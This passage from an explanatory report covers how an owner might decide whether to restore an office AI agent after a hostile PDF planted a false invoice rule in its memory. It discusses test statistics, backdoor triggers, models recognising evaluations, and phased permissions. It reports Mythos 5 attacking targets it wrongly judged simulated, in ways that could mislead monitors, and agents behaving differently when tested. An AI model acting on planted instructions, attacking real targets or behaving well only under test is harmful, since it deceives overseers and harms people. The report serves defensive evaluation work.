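The formula assumes that each trial is independent. If the owner writes 30 versions of the PDF and runs each ten times, the ten runs of one version will tend to agree. A common correction replaces $n$ with

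$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per version and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If every run of a version gives the same result, they are worth only 30. More versions are therefore better than more repeats.

A faulty test can also produce 300 clean results, for instance if the PDF never reached the model. To check for this, the owner can run the same tests on an isolated copy of Thursday's turned agent, which ought to fail them.

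The bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the trials. Suppose the false rule affects only invoices above $10,000, and one invoice in 200 is that large. A random sample of 300 invoices would contain no large ones about 22% of the time, so the owner should include some deliberately. That works only for triggers the owner can think of, and a backdoor in the weights may respond only to a phrase nobody would guess.

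Gaps in coverage can mislead experienced investigators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan that found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

An attacker can also choose the input and try again. If 1% of hostile documents would turn the agent, an attacker who sends 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

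### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Today's newer models can probably do better.

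This measures an ability that the researchers asked the models to use. It does not show that a model would think about tests unprompted or change its behaviour if it did, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But in an Anthropic experiment cited in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases after researchers altered its internal activity to make it less inclined to mention a test.

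A model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that knowledge about tests picked up in training may make a model behave more safely even when it never mentions a test. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

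The effect on the bound can be large. If the agent recognises a share $r$ of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the rest count, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 10% instead of 1% if the agent recognises 90% of the trials as tests ($r = 0.9$). If it recognises all of them, the trials prove nothing about how it behaves in real work.

Whether the agent recognises that it is being tested probably matters less for a planted memory than for hostile behaviour in the weights. The office agent treats the invoice rule as its user's wish, so it has no reason to hide the rule. But a model that suspects a test may be more cautious about a strange sentence in a PDF, which would make the replay look safer than Monday's real session was.

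Believing that a situation is simulated can also make an agent behave worse. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* adds that such reasoning can mislead monitors, because it makes the action look justified. An owner shouldn't dismiss a relapse in testing just because the agent thought it was being tested.

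Tests built from the agent's own past sessions should be harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. The owner can check a set of tests by mixing them with real sessions and asking a spare copy of the model to pick out the tests, though this assumes the copy answers honestly.

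### Restore, restrict or replace?

| Option | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the agent as it was | The service returns quickly | The model's weakness and the damage it could do |
| Restore it with fewer permissions | Each relapse does less damage | The chance of a relapse; people also have to do some of the work |
| Replace the model | A relapse may become less likely | Poisoned memory, files and settings; the owner also has to repeat every test |

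Restoring the agent unchanged makes sense only if the owner has closed the route the attacker used and a relapse would do little damage. For most owners, cutting the agent's permissions is the most efficient way to reduce the risk. Suppose the agent can make payments of up to $50,000, and 300 clean trials can't rule out a relapse rate as high as 1%. The average loss could then be as high as $500 per payment. Capping payments at $500 reduces that to $5. Achieving the same reduction through testing alone would take about 30,000 clean trials.

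A cap enforced by the bank also works whether or not the agent can tell when it is being tested. AISI argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that its own test environments must likewise prevent harm even if a model misbehaves.

Replacing the model can help when the behaviour comes from the model itself. In reruns from the same point, Mythos 5 began its attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

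A new model given the old memory may follow the same false rule, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Replacing the model is therefore most useful if the owner has reason to suspect its weights.

### Official guidance on returning to service

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), general guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises responders to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to fix the root causes before putting a restored system back into production. They should then monitor the system and declare the recovery over only when it meets set criteria. If a skilled attacker's methods remain partly unknown, NIST suggests that the hardware may need replacing.

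Most of this carries over to agents, but the recovery section doesn't mention them, and each organisation has to choose its own criteria. Checking a backup is also harder with an agent, because a scanner can look for known malware, but the false invoice rule is an ordinary English sentence. A newer draft, NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), is for manufacturers.

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, comes closest to answering this question. It recommends testing procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, keeping versions so that operators can return to known-good behaviour, and increasing access in phases. It also acknowledges that agents may behave differently under evaluation and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". But it sets no tests or thresholds for returning a compromised agent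 to service. One safeguard it recommends is that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The office agent would have passed that check on Thursday, because the attack changed only its memory.

Product guidance has the same gap. Google Cloud tells customers to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the running instance, but it does not explain how to decide when a replacement may start.

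Until better guidance exists, an owner can combine phased access with the 3/n bound and decide on each permission separately, much as OpenAI re-enabled its cyber tests case by case. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Stage | What the office agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write invoices that a person checks and sends | 300 in a row with no wrong recipient or account |
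| Limited sending | Send invoices under $1,000 to addresses on file | 1,000 more without a relapse, including fresh tests with hostile documents |
| Payments | Pay known suppliers, with a person approving any new account | None; the approval rule stays |

The drafting stage also tests the agent on real work, which gives it fewer clues that anyone is testing it. If the agent relapses at any stage, it should go back to quarantine and the count should restart. At 50 invoices a week, the first stage takes six weeks and the second at least 20, so a small company may decide never to restore the agent's access to payments.
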